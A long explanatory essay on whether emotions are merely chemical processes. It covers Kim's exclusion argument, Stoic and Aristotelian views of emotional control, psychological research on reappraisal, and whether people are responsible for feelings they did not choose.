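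Emotions can also distort choices by distorting beliefs. A man in love may want so badly for his partner to be faithful that he overlooks strong evidence of an affair. Emotion can cause this kind of self-deception by giving a person a strong wish and directing his attention away from whatever would disappoint him. But emotions can also correct beliefs. Brady points out that someone afraid before giving a wedding toast may start to ask whether a dull toast would really be so terrible.

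Motivated belief can occur without strong emotion, however. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study that supported their view more convincing, and both groups said they had become surer of their views. Psychologists still disagree about how irrational this is, since a person with good grounds for a view may sensibly be suspicious of a study that contradicts it.

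Nobody concludes from such experiments that beliefs are arational, meaning that evidence has no bearing on them. The students' mistake, if they made one, was to weigh the evidence unfairly. Panic, misplaced dread and a lover's blindness give the same limited support to the claim that emotions are irrational. They show that emotions often respond badly to reasons, which would be impossible if emotions did not respond to reasons at all.

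## If an emotion is a physical process, are its reasons explained away?

In *De Anima*, Aristotle compared two definitions of anger, as boiling blood and as a desire for revenge, to two descriptions of a house. A house can be described as stones, bricks and timber, or as a shelter against wind, rain and heat. Both descriptions are true, and a house made of bricks is still a shelter. Aristotle thought a complete account would combine the two, and that a definition of anger should include the movement in the body, its cause and its purpose.

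Aristotle also noticed that emotions depend heavily on the state of the body. People sometimes stay calm through violent events, and at other times something trivial upsets them because their bodies are already tense. Someone who thinks anger is *only* a chemical reaction could use this observation to argue that a man's anger comes entirely from his body and not at all from his reasons.

### How a brain process could be anger

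Suppose a man is angry at John, who has stolen his car, and a certain process is going on in the man's brain. On the simplest account, the anger *is* the process, just as water is H2O. In the mid-twentieth century some philosophers proposed that whole categories of mental states are identical to types of brain process, so that anger in general would be one such type. Discovering this would be a *reduction*, because it would show that something psychological is something neuroscientists can describe in their own terms.

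The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that creatures with very different brains can be in the same mental state. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* notes that hunger for fish involves different neural activity in a shark and in a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* adds that even two people in pain are probably in slightly different neurological states. The same is presumably true of anger. Siegel and colleagues found no bodily pattern unique to anger, though they measured responses such as heart rate, not brain activity.

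Philosophers say that a physical process *realises* anger when it makes up the anger on a particular occasion. Anger is *multiply realisable* if different processes can do this, as one shelter can consist of brick and another of timber. Many philosophers conclude that every episode of anger consists of a physical process, but that anger in general is not any one type of physical process and so does not reduce to chemistry. This position is called *non-reductive physicalism*.

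### Explaining anger or explaining it away

A physical explanation of something doesn't always explain it away. Physicists have shown that lightning is an electrical discharge, but lightning is still real, since the discharge lights up the sky and sets fire to trees, as people always thought lightning did. Now suppose a family blames a ghost for curtains that move at night, and then finds a draught from a cracked window. This explains the ghost away, because the draught moves the curtains by itself and the family no longer has any reason to believe in the ghost.

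People who call anger only a chemical reaction seem to think that the angry man's reasons are explained away like the ghost. Nahmias, in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, draws a similar distinction for decisions. Neuroscientists would explain away the ability to make rational decisions if they found that people cannot recognise reasons or act on them, but they would explain how the ability works if they found the brain processes by which people weigh reasons.

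Nahmias compares the idea that the mind is a brain process to the discovery that the earth moves. He thinks people accepted that discovery without much distress because Galileo could explain why they do not feel the motion. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because the discovery showed that people were wrong to believe the earth stands still, even though it still feels that way to them. An account of anger in the brain could likewise leave the feeling unchanged and still show that angry people are wrong about why they are angry.

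### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that non-reductive physicalism leaves mental states with nothing to do. If the man in the example shouts at John, Kim's *exclusion argument* goes roughly as follows:

1. The man's anger causes him to shout.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring it about. A shout is a physical event, so some process in the man's brain is enough to bring it about.
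3. The brain process realises the man's anger but is not identical with it.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, it has no other cause at the same time, unless the two causes are independent, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish.
5. The anger and the brain process are not independent, because the process makes up the anger.
6. So the brain process causes the shout, and the anger does not.

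The conclusion contradicts step 1, so one of the other steps must be false if anger ever makes people shout.

Philosophers usually defend step 2 by pointing out that energy is conserved, which seems to leave no room for a push from outside the physical world, and that neuroscientists have traced many kinds of behaviour to brain activity. Kim defended step 4 partly by arguing that the alternative requires too much coincidence. Houses rarely burn down from two causes at once, but people act on their beliefs and feelings hundreds of times a day, and it would be extraordinary if each of these acts had two sufficient causes.

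Kim used the argument against non-reductive physicalism. He thought most mental states could be reduced to physical ones, which would make step 3 false. Someone who wants to keep the slogan would have to give up step 1 instead and hold that the brain produces anger but anger causes nothing, a view called *epiphenomenalism*.

Epiphenomenalism would cover much more than emotions, because Kim's exclusion argument applies just as well to a calm decision to buy bread or a belief based on evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument that a person knows a conclusion only if her reasons for it cause her to believe it. If that is right, someone who used the exclusion argument to show that emotions are only chemistry would have to admit that the evidence played no part in convincing him.

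The argument may also apply to chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it threatens any property that different physical processes can realise. A surge of adrenaline is such a property, since countless arrangements of molecules would count as one. A defender of the slogan could reply that each surge is some arrangement of molecules, so the two don't compete. But then a non-reductive physicalist could say the same about each episode of anger.

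### Is the anger identical with the brain process?

Robb (2013) defends this kind of reply in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*. On his view, brain processes cannot exclude mental causes, because every mental property is a physical property. If the man's anger is the process in his brain, the shout has only one cause, and it is correct to call that cause anger.

An identity theorist still has to explain how an octopus and a person could both be angry. Some say that "anger" covers several different states, such as anger-in-humans and anger-in-octopuses, but then anger is no longer a single kind of thing. Robb instead distinguishes a general type from its particular instances, as someone might distinguish the colour red from the redness of one tomato. On this view, one person's anger is a particular physical state that belongs both to the type anger and to a type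 that neuroscientists study. An octopus's state could belong to the first type but not the second.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, also focus on what counts as one event. They argue that Kim relied on an unstated assumption about this, and that the assumption could be enough by itself to rule out non-reductive physicalism. In Kim's theory, a mental event and a physical event are the same only if the mental property involved is the same as the physical property. His opponents need not accept this. A man's stroll at noon can also be his exercise for the day, and his legs don't seem to be doing two things. If the man's anger and the brain process are one event in the same way, neither excludes the other.

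These replies keep the anger from being explained away, but not yet the man's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a high note. The note may have a meaning, but only its sound breaks the glass. Perhaps the man's anger likewise causes his shout only through its electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that it is about John's theft contributes nothing. The American philosopher Donald Davidson answered a similar worry by arguing that events cause what they cause however people describe them. Most philosophers find this answer unsatisfactory because some properties of an event plainly matter to its effects and others do not.

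Under Kim's principle about explanations, a physical explanation of an emotion does not automatically rule out the person's reasons for it. In *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, a Spanish version of a paper on mechanism and purpose, Kim (1990) argued that an event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent. He was responding to Norman Malcolm, who denied in 1968 that the same action can have both a physiological explanation and one in terms of the person's goals and beliefs. Kim allowed both as long as one is incomplete or depends on the other. "He shouted because John stole his car" can therefore be true alongside an account of the man's neurons, if the activity of those neurons is how he registered the theft.

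### Would he have shouted if he had not been angry?

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, think the mistake is in step 4. They start from an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and it pecks at a crimson target. Crimson is a shade of red, so the target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck. But a scarlet target would have had the same effect, so it is more accurate to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red.

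List and Menzies conclude that a cause must make a difference to its effect. In situations relevantly like the actual one, the effect must occur if the cause is present and must not occur if it is absent. They apply this to research by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate. If a few neurons had fired in a different order, the monkey would still have intended to reach for the same target and done so. On List and Menzies's account, the intention therefore caused the movement and the exact pattern of firing did not, although that pattern was sufficient for the movement.

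Here the mental cause excludes the physical one, which is the reverse of Kim's result. List and Menzies do not think this always happens. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the target's being crimson would have made the difference and its being red would not. The man would probably still have shouted if his anger had involved a slightly different pattern of firing, but he would not have shouted if he had not been angry. The exact tremor in his voice, though, may well depend on physiological details.

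The same test shows how the man's case differs from the soprano's. The glass would still have shattered if she had sung other words at the same pitch and volume. But the man would not have been shouting at John if he had been angry about something his sister did, so what his anger is about affects what he does.

Kim would reply that causing something means producing it, not just making a difference to it. The cut in a screen would not be there if the knife's shadow had not been there, but the shadow did not make the cut. List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor anyone else has explained clearly what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, a man who takes a contraceptive pill has produced his own failure to get pregnant.

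James Woodward's *interventionist* theory offers a better answer to the shadow example. On this theory, researchers find causes by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes with it. Changing the lighting can remove a knife's shadow, but the knife will still cut. If a friend changes the man's mind about John, the shouting will probably stop. Critics object that the friend also changes the man's brain, so this doesn't test the anger separately. Woodward replies that nobody could change a mental state while leaving its physical basis exactly as it was, so a fair test should not require this. That seems reasonable. It doesn't tell us whether the anger or its physical basis moves the man's vocal cords, but to find out whether his reasons matter, we only need to know what he would have done without them.

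### Hacker on brain states and reasons

In *The Conceptual Framework for the Investigation of Emotions*, the Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker argues that researchers who identify emotions with brain states confuse an emotion with the neural processes that make it possible for an animal to feel it. He argues mostly against Damasio, who described an emotion as a collection of bodily changes in response to a thought. Hacker points out that a person can fear a rise in inflation without any change in her pulse, and can be grateful for a favour for the rest of her life without sweating whenever she thinks of it. A blush of shame may also look the same as a blush of embarrassment, so one has to know what the person is blushing about to tell which it is.

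Hacker's main argument is that if emotions were just collections of bodily changes, people could not have good reasons for them or be answerable for them. A man's fast heartbeat may have an explanation, but he does not have grounds for it, whereas he can have good grounds for being ashamed. Similarly, we can tell him that he ought to be ashamed of himself, but not that he ought to raise his pulse.

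This argument is strong against the view that an emotion is a racing heart, but weaker against the view that it is a more complicated process in the brain. Suppose someone ought to apologise for forgetting a friend's birthday. If he apologises aloud, his apology consists of vibrations in the air. It would be odd to say he ought to vibrate the air at certain frequencies, but this doesn't show that he must add something non-physical to the vibrations. Similarly, "he ought to be ashamed" could be true even if his shame would consist of neural activity that nobody would describe as a duty.

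Hacker could answer that the same sounds from a parrot would not be an apology. The friendship, the birthday and the custom of apologising help make the person's words an apology. Similarly, he says that what counts as a good reason for pride or resentment depends partly on a person's society. Perhaps no description of a man's brain, however detailed, would be enough to show that he is angry about a theft, because theft depends on facts about property and other people.

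This creates a puzzle about how his anger could be a response to a theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the puzzle with a vending machine. A coin is a quarter because it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds only to the coin's physical features, so a good forgery would work just as well. Similarly, neurons respond to signals from other neurons, not to theft as such. Yet vending machines are useful because nearly everything with the right physical features is a quarter. The man's brain could work similarly if the signals that make him angry usually reach it because someone has wronged him. His anger would then *track* wrongs, meaning it would usually occur when someone had wronged him and not otherwise. A false report of a theft would also make him angry, just as a forged coin would work in the machine.

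### Do reasons need something non-physical?

Some philosophers think that a physical account will always leave out what it is like to be angry. David Chalmers, for example, argues that subjective experiences such as pains are not objective chemical interactions. Kim partly agreed in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*. He treated the felt qualities of experience as an apparent exception to his reductive view, but thought that the similarities and differences between them show up in behaviour and can in principle be reduced. If he is right, neuroscientists could explain how a person tells rage from fear, though perhaps not why rage feels the way it does.

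Traditional dualists, such as Descartes, believe that a non-physical mind acts on the body. They have to reject step 2 of the exclusion argument and explain how the mind can move a body without breaking the conservation laws. Dualists who accept step 2 find Kim's argument harder to answer than other philosophers do, because if the brain is enough to produce the shout, there is nothing left for a separate feeling of rage to cause.

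If any form of dualism is true, the physical claim is false in the strong sense, since part of an episode of anger is not physiological. But that alone would not show that anger responds to reasons. A non-physical pang of rage could come and go regardless of what John did, as an itch could. Nahmias similarly points out that saying Romeo has a soul does not explain how his love leads him to climb a wall to kiss Juliet.

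### Anger caused by coffee

A chemical explanation can sometimes explain anger away, as the draught explained away the ghost. Solomon argued that when anger is due entirely to too little sleep and too much coffee, the person cannot stay angry after discovering this. Suppose a writer is furious about a review. A friend remembers that harsher reviews have never bothered him, and notices that he was up all night and is on his fourth cup of coffee. She can say that he is angry about the review only because he has not slept. Solomon thought the writer could not sincerely say this of himself and stay angry, much as nobody can sincerely say "It is raining, but I don't believe it." To be angry about the review, he has to believe that the review made him angry.

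Solomon explained this with his theory that anger is a judgement. If the writer accepts that his anger comes entirely from coffee and lack of sleep, he in effect withdraws the judgement that the reviewer wronged him. Solomon thought this was the truth behind Freud's idea that people can defuse an emotion by becoming conscious of it.

This need not happen. The visitor on the glass platform stays afraid although she knows she is safe, and the writer might likewise go on feeling that the reviewer is a fool. He would also be too quick to drop the judgement altogether, because the review may really be unfair. Someone who discovers that he believed a train left at noon only because of a misprint in an old timetable needs to look up the time, since the train may still leave at noon. The writer, too, should read the review again after a night's sleep. If it is unfair, he will then have a reason to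 be angry.

Coffee is also rarely the whole cause. More often a colleague really has been rude, and someone who would normally be annoyed is furious because she is tired. Hacker notes that we can accept someone's grounds for jealousy and still criticise its intensity. Similarly, lack of sleep can explain away the difference between annoyance and fury without explaining away the annoyance.

List and Menzies's test can also be used to ask what made a difference to the emotion itself. A chemical explanation undermines an emotion when it shows that the person would have had it whatever its object was like. If four cups of coffee would have made the writer furious at any review, his fury is no evidence about this one. Similarly, people who know that an injection of adrenaline has made their hearts pound don't need to look for a danger or an insult to explain the pounding.

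A chemical explanation does not undermine an emotion when it describes how the person responded to what the emotion is about. Suppose a neighbour tells a man that she saw John steal his car, and he gets angry. Her voice makes his eardrums vibrate, neurons fire, and his adrenal glands release adrenaline. This process is how the theft made him angry, and a scientist could describe every stage of it without finding any reason to think he was angry about something else. It would have gone differently if the neighbour had said that John was washing the car as a favour.

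Nahmias imagines a person watching a film of her own brain as she chooses between two jobs. If it shows that she chose the second job because she wanted a challenge, she will not be surprised or dismayed. If it shows that the tone of voice used to make the offer mattered more than anything she had considered, she has reason to doubt the decision, even though both films would show only neural activity.

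Some cases are harder to classify. A woman has laughed off her husband's unkind jokes for years, and one night, when she is exhausted, she loses her temper over one of them. Tiredness helps to explain why she is angry that night, but the jokes were unkind, and she may have been wrong to laugh them off. Exhaustion may have made her judge the jokes more accurately, or it may have made her angry at everything. To find out, we can check whether she also snapped at people who had done nothing. Calm can be misleading too when it has a chemical cause. If a man on a strong sedative feels nothing when he learns that his business partner has robbed him, his calm is no evidence that the robbery was trivial.

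## How much control do people have over what they feel?

Someone who learns that a friend has cheated her may flush and clench her fists before she has had time to think. Moments like this are the best evidence for the control claim, that emotions happen to people and are not up to them. According to the argument behind the slogan, emotions must be beyond our control because they are physical processes, and physical processes run their course whatever the person thinks. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, would have rejected that inference, since they accepted something close to the physical claim and still held that emotions are up to us.

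### Seneca and the first shock of anger

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, the Stoics thought the soul was a body, a mixture of air and fire that runs through the whole person. They put its centre in the chest and counted every mental state as a physical state of the soul. Two of the centre's powers are *impression*, the way things appear to a person, and *assent*, the acceptance of that appearance. Nussbaum borrowed these as the stages of judgement in her account of grief.

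Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, used a rolling cylinder to explain how assent could be up to someone in a wholly physical world. The cylinder needs a push to start it down a slope, but it keeps rolling because it is round, and a cube would soon stop. An insult is like the push. Whether it makes a person angry depends on her character and what she is prepared to assent to, and her character is as physical as the cylinder's shape. This account gives people less freedom than some of them want, but it distinguishes a blush, which happens without assent, from a grudge, which depends on it.

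In *To Novatus on Anger*, Seneca listed reactions that no reasoning can prevent, such as shivering under cold water, blushing at foul language and feeling dizzy at the edge of a precipice. Even the bravest soldier may turn pale as he puts on his armour. Seneca thought the first jolt people feel when someone seems to have wronged them is also one of these reactions, and that even a wise person feels it. But he said the jolt is not anger, just as an audience's frown at a shipwreck on stage is not grief. In his view, a person is angry only when she has accepted that she was wronged and seeks revenge.

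Seneca described how anger develops from there. After the involuntary jolt, the person wants revenge because she thinks it would be right. A judgement produced this wish, so another judgement can remove it. If she doesn't stop at this point, she comes to want revenge whether it is right or not, and can no longer reason herself out of it. So even Seneca thought that people can lose control of their anger, which is why he advised them to act early.

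Richard Sorabji's *Seneca's Defence First Movements as Answering Posidonius* explains how the distinction could help someone. A man whose knees are knocking can tell himself that this is only a shock and not yet fear. That thought will steady him only if he also doubts that what he is facing is really bad, and he needs time to do this between the shock and the emotion. Plutarch, who was not a Stoic, thought anger allowed this time because, like a fire, it gives off smoke before it catches. Hieronymus of Rhodes, an earlier philosopher, thought anger arises too quickly for anyone to notice it starting.

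Plutarch also accused the Stoics of playing with words. He said that when critics pointed to the Stoics' own tears and trembling, they renamed these reactions "bites" to avoid calling them distress or fear. But Sorabji thinks Seneca had an argument to defend. Another Stoic, Posidonius, had given three examples of emotion without the relevant judgement: the emotions of animals, those stirred by wordless music, and tears that people themselves think unjustified. Seneca mentioned all three and classed them as mere appearances or involuntary first movements.

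If involuntary reactions don't count as emotions, then every emotion is up to us, but only by definition. Seneca would have to say that the visitor on the glass platform, whose knees shake although she knows she is safe, is not afraid. Most people would say she is afraid but not giving in to it. His main point holds either way. She can't choose whether her knees shake, but she has some say over whether she treats the platform as dangerous.

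### Solomon's claim that people choose their emotions

Solomon went further than the Stoics when he argued in 1973 that people choose their emotions. He thought that anger is a judgement, and that judgements are things people do. He admitted that a man cannot simply choose to be angry at John, but has to make himself angry by doing something else, such as dwelling on John's minor failings until they look like a pattern of deceit. But Solomon thought most actions are like this. An assassin has to pull a trigger or push a button to kill a dictator, and the killing is still something he does.

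The comparison is weaker than it looks. An assassin who wants to kill a dictator only has to pull the trigger and aim well. Someone who sets out to be angry also has to come to see the other person as having wronged him, and wanting to see it that way is not enough. Suppose a man is offered a thousand pounds to be angry for one minute at a stranger who has done nothing. He could pretend, or think about somebody who once cheated him, but the money gives him no reason to think the stranger did anything wrong. Solomon's partial answer was that people cannot simply choose their other judgements either. But even if people have as much control over anger as over belief, most don't think they choose their beliefs.

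Solomon gave a better example, in which Joanie wants to go to a party and her husband doesn't. He asks whether she has picked up his shirts from the laundry, and when she says no he flies into a rage, although he has plenty of shirts. The quarrel ends any chance of the party, and he goes back to the television. Solomon thought the purpose of the rage, to let the husband stay at home, best explained it.

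Solomon then raised an objection he considered uniquely powerful, which is that the husband cannot be aware of this purpose at the time. If he thought "I am getting angry so that I can watch television," he would stop being angry and would at most be pretending. Solomon replied that people often have purposes they do not recognise. A man might lose his wedding ring because of what he thinks of his marriage, but if he knew this was why, he would be making a gesture rather than losing the ring. Solomon concluded that emotions are choices, though he admitted he was never aware of choosing one.

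A simpler explanation of the husband's rage is that perhaps his outbursts have ended arguments before, and people tend to repeat what works. A toddler's tantrums can become more frequent because they get results, without the toddler choosing to have one. So an emotion can serve a purpose that nobody chose. The example still counts against the idea that anger simply boils over, because the husband seems to get angry when he stands to gain from it. This pattern also gives him something to work on, since Solomon allowed that he might know, at calmer times, that he uses anger to manipulate people.

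Ratcliffe questions whether judgements, in Solomon's sense, are things people do at all. In later essays Solomon described them as mostly unspoken and unreflective, more like perceptions than decisions. Ratcliffe replies that he would have great difficulty seeing the computer in front of him as anything but a computer. Solomon also compared emotions to thoughts that come from nowhere and still belong to the thinker. Ratcliffe thinks that in such cases we control whether we cultivate the thought and whether we act on it, which is close to what Seneca said about the first shock.

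By 2001 Solomon had given up the strong claim and wrote that only some aspects of emotional judgement are "clearly within our control." *Between existentialism and the human sciences* (2012) traces the change partly to his reading of anthropology, and describes his early position as more extreme than that of Sartre, who was notorious for his belief in absolute freedom. Solomon still made the practical claim that people do better to think of their emotions as their own responsibility, because they will then try to change the ones they can. In 1973 he had gone further, writing that to believe one has the power is to have it. Believing it will not stop a woman from blushing, but it may lead her to ask whether she has misjudged a friend.

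### Control through character

Aristotle placed control much earlier than Seneca did, in the years before the emotion. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argued that people become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking, as athletes become fit by training. He compared a bad character to a thrown stone, which the thrower can't take back but could have chosen not to throw. Similarly, a man who became ill by ignoring his doctors and living badly can't get well by wishing, although he could once have avoided the illness.

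The same reasoning applies to a bad temper. A man who has spent twenty years dwelling on grievances and shouting at waiters may be unable to stay calm when his soup is cold. If the claim that people can't control their feelings means only that they can't control them in the moment, it can be true of him even though he helped make himself bad-tempered.

Aristotle considered the objection that everyone aims at what appears good to them, but nobody seems to control that appearance because it depends on their character. This objection is still hard to answer. He replied that if people are somehow responsible for their character, they are also somehow responsible for how things appear to them. If they are not, virtue is no more voluntary than vice, and good people deserve no more credit than bad people deserve blame. This reply shows what follows if people aren't responsible for their character,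 but it doesn't show that they are. Children learn much of their temper from adults they did not choose. Aristotle himself said only that we are partly responsible for our characters, and that people control their actions from beginning to end but control only the beginnings of their characters.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, combined this with an account of single episodes of emotion. In *Good and evil in the passions of the soul*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he held that passions, which he thought people share with other animals, are neither morally good nor bad in themselves. They become good or bad when they are voluntary, which happens when the will either commands them or fails to check them. So a man who notices himself getting angrier and goes on listing his wife's faults is angry voluntarily, even if he didn't choose to become angry. Elsewhere in the *Summa*,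 Aquinas said that a passion may arise too suddenly for reason to command it, though reason might have prevented it if the person had foreseen it.

Aquinas also distinguished passions that come before a person's judgement from those that follow it. He thought that pity felt before judgement clouds it and so makes an act of charity less praiseworthy, just as sudden anger makes a wrong less serious. But someone who has already decided to help may choose to let herself feel pity, because it will make her act more promptly. The slogan leaves out this kind of control, in which people call up an emotion because it is useful, as a campaigner might reread the accident reports before a public meeting.

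Robert Miner, in *Thomas Aquinas on the Passions*, concludes that Aquinas held people ultimately responsible for their passions even when they could not have controlled a particular one. On this reading, two people can be equally unable to control their anger in the moment but differ in their responsibility for it, if one had no warning and the other has a temper he could have done something about.

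### Reappraisal, distraction and hiding a feeling

Psychologists have tested how much people can change an emotion when they try. Most of this research uses a model that James Gross of Stanford University published in 1998, which sorts the attempts by when they happen. Suppose a woman is dreading a meeting with a hostile colleague. In *situation selection*, she decides whether to go at all. In *situation modification*, she goes but asks a friend to sit next to her. In *attentional deployment*, she looks at her notes instead of his face. In *cognitive change*, she thinks about the meeting differently, perhaps reminding herself that he is rude to everyone, which psychologists call *reappraisal*. In *response modulation*, she is already upset and tries to change the reaction itself by keeping her face still or breathing slowly.

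Reappraisal is the strategy most relevant to the control claim, because it changes an emotion by changing how the person thinks about what the emotion is about. It is also the closest to the Stoic advice. Albert Ellis and Aaron Beck, who developed the cognitive therapies that rely on it, both acknowledged the Stoics' influence.

In an early test, Gross showed 120 students a film of an arm amputation. He asked some to think about it in a detached, technical way and others to hide what they felt, and gave the rest no such instructions. The students who took the detached view felt less disgust. Those who hid their feelings looked less disgusted but felt just as disgusted, and their physical arousal increased in some respects.

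Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran combined 306 comparisons of this kind in a meta-analysis, *Dealing With Feeling* (2012). The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means the emotion changed in the direction people intended.

| What people tried to do | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Distract themselves | 0.27 |
| Concentrate on the feeling or its cause | −0.26 |
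| Think differently about the event | 0.36 |
| Think differently about their own reaction | 0.23 |
| Take another perspective, such as a detached observer's | 0.45 |
| Hide the outward signs | 0.32 |
| Suppress the feeling itself | −0.04 |
| Suppress thoughts of the event | −0.12 |

An effect of 0.36 means that the average person who thought differently about the event did better than about 64% of the comparison group. That is a useful degree of control, but far less than choosing what to feel. The figure for hiding the outward signs mostly reflects how people behaved, not how they felt. Trying not to have the feeling had no effect on average. People who try to control anger by ordering themselves to stop feeling it will conclude from experience that they have no control, but asking whether the insult was intended may make them less angry.

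In 2021, Ke Wang, Amit Goldenberg, Charles Dorison and a large international team published *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions. Participants looked at news photographs about the pandemic. The researchers taught some of them to reinterpret the situation, for example by remembering that people had got through hard times before, and others to look for something good that might come of it, such as a new appreciation of friends. Both groups reported fewer negative emotions and more positive ones than people who reflected on their feelings or received no strategy. The effects were small to medium, and the two kinds of reappraisal worked about equally well. Feeling better did not make people less willing to take precautions against the virus.

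This is strong evidence that reappraisal works outside the few countries where psychologists usually test it. But the participants rated their own feelings shortly after learning a technique for improving them, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also could not show whether anyone was still using the technique a month later.

Reappraisal works less well when emotion or stress is intense. In 2011 Gal Sheppes and colleagues found that people who could choose how to deal with unpleasant pictures mostly reappraised the mild ones but distracted themselves from the intense ones. In 2013 Candace Raio, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues taught people to reduce their fear of pictures that came with a mild electric shock. The next day, some of them held a hand in icy water before seeing the pictures again, and others used warm water. Only the warm-water group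 could still reduce their fear. The hiker who meets a grizzly is under far more stress than the people in that experiment, so she probably has little control over her fear in the first seconds. That doesn't mean a man who has resented his sister for years has equally little control over his resentment.

Reappraisal is not always an improvement, either, because people can use it to talk themselves out of a fitting emotion. The woman who laughed off her husband's unkind jokes for years may have done this.

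### Drugs, therapy and the brain

Someone who believes anxiety is only chemistry might expect a drug to affect it in a way that conversation cannot. In 2002 Tomas Furmark and colleagues in Sweden compared the two in people with social phobia, an intense fear of other people's scrutiny. Eighteen patients took the antidepressant citalopram, had group cognitive behavioural therapy, or stayed on a waiting list. Before and after nine weeks, each patient gave a speech to an audience while a PET scanner measured blood flow in the brain.

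The patients on citalopram and those in therapy improved by similar amounts, while those on the waiting list did not improve. In both treated groups, speaking in public produced less activity than before treatment in and around the amygdala and the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure involved in memory. The patients whose activity in these areas fell most tended to be doing better a year later.

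With so few patients, the study could easily have missed differences between the treatments. It also doesn't show that reduced amygdala activity caused the improvement, since anyone who becomes less afraid, for whatever reason, should have a less active amygdala during a speech. The therapy also combined talking with practice in facing feared situations, so its effects can't be credited to talking alone. Lewis Baxter and colleagues found a similar overlap in 1992 in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In depression, however, Kimberly Goldapple and colleagues reported in 2004 that activity in parts of the frontal cortex fell in patients who recovered with cognitive therapy but rose in patients who recovered on the antidepressant paroxetine.

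Both patterns count against the slogan. Talking, practising and reconsidering what an audience is likely to think all change the brain, sometimes in the same places as a drug. This must be so if emotions are physical, because any change in what a person feels is then a change in her body. The fact that an anxiety is physical is therefore no reason to think that reasoning cannot alter it, and the fact that a pill relieves it does not show that the patient's beliefs about audiences played no part in causing it.

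### Barrett on responsibility for concepts

Barrett's theory, like Aristotle's, places much of people's control over an emotion before the emotion occurs. If the brain makes an episode of anger by applying a concept of anger to the body and the situation, then what a person feels depends on which concepts she has and how readily her brain uses them, which she doesn't choose at the time. In *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett says that babies can't choose the concepts other people give them, but adults can choose much of what they expose themselves to, and so what they learn. Adults therefore bear some responsibility for their concepts and the resulting emotions. She mainly means that they can take deliberate steps to change them, and she distinguishes this responsibility from fault.

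Learning to put feelings into words is one such step, and there is some evidence that it helps. In 2012 Katharina Kircanski, Matthew Lieberman and Michelle Craske asked 88 people who were afraid of spiders to approach a live tarantula. Some described their fear aloud as they approached, while others tried to think of the spider as less threatening, distracted themselves or used no strategy. A week later, those who had named their fear sweated less than the others when near a tarantula, though they did not report less fear. This fits Barrett's theory, but other theories could explain it too, because saying "I'm frightened that it will jump on me" may just make a person pay attention to the spider.

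Barrett's claim also has the weakness that Aristotle tried to address, because a person's existing concepts affect which books she picks up, which friends she keeps and whether it occurs to her that she might see things differently. A man who grew up among people who treated every accidental shove as a challenge did not choose what counted as an insult to him at eighteen. By forty he has had more than twenty years to learn otherwise, but that time helps him little if everyone he knows still sees a shove as a challenge.

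## Can a person be responsible for a feeling they did not choose?

The excuse claim assumes that people are responsible only for what is up to them. Some philosophers reject this and think a person can be to blame for a feeling that she never chose and could not have stopped.

Suppose Clare's friend Beth phones to say that she has failed her final law exam. Clare says she is sorry and sincerely offers to come round. But when she heard the news she felt a rush of pleasure, which she did not choose and never lets Beth see. Nobody thinks the law should punish Clare for this, or even that a stranger should tell her off. But would Beth have grounds for resentment if she found out, or should Clare feel guilty?

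### Why blame might require control

*Volitionism* is the view that people are responsible only for what they directly or indirectly chose. Neil Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005) defends it against several of the writers discussed below. Volitionism easily explains why nobody blames a person for her height or for catching pneumonia. It also seems fair, because it protects people from blame they had no chance to avoid.

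Volitionists hold that a person can be to blame for a fault she could not control at the time. A doctor who lacks the skill to save a patient can still be to blame for the harm if she took the job knowing what skills it required. Levy adds that control requires knowledge. If plants turned out to feel pain, people who had stepped on them with no reason to suspect it would not be to blame. So on his view Clare is to blame only if she knew, or should have known, that something she did or failed to do would lead her to enjoy her friends' failures.

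A volitionist can accept that Clare's pleasure is a process in her brain and still blame her for it if her choices could have affected that process. People have some control over their feelings, through reappraisal and the habits they form, so volitionists can hold them responsible for some emotions.

### Adams on anger and ingratitude

The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams began *Involuntary Sins* (1985) with a verse from the Gospel of Matthew, in which Jesus says that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgment. Adams thought that most people agree. Most people also think that we are accountable only for what is voluntary, but anger is not voluntary in the way that sitting down is. People get angry while trying hard not to, and sometimes fail to get angry when they think their dignity requires it. Adams concluded that we can be accountable for things that are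 not voluntary, including anger without cause. By a "sin" he meant anything blameworthy in itself, and his argument does not rely on religion.

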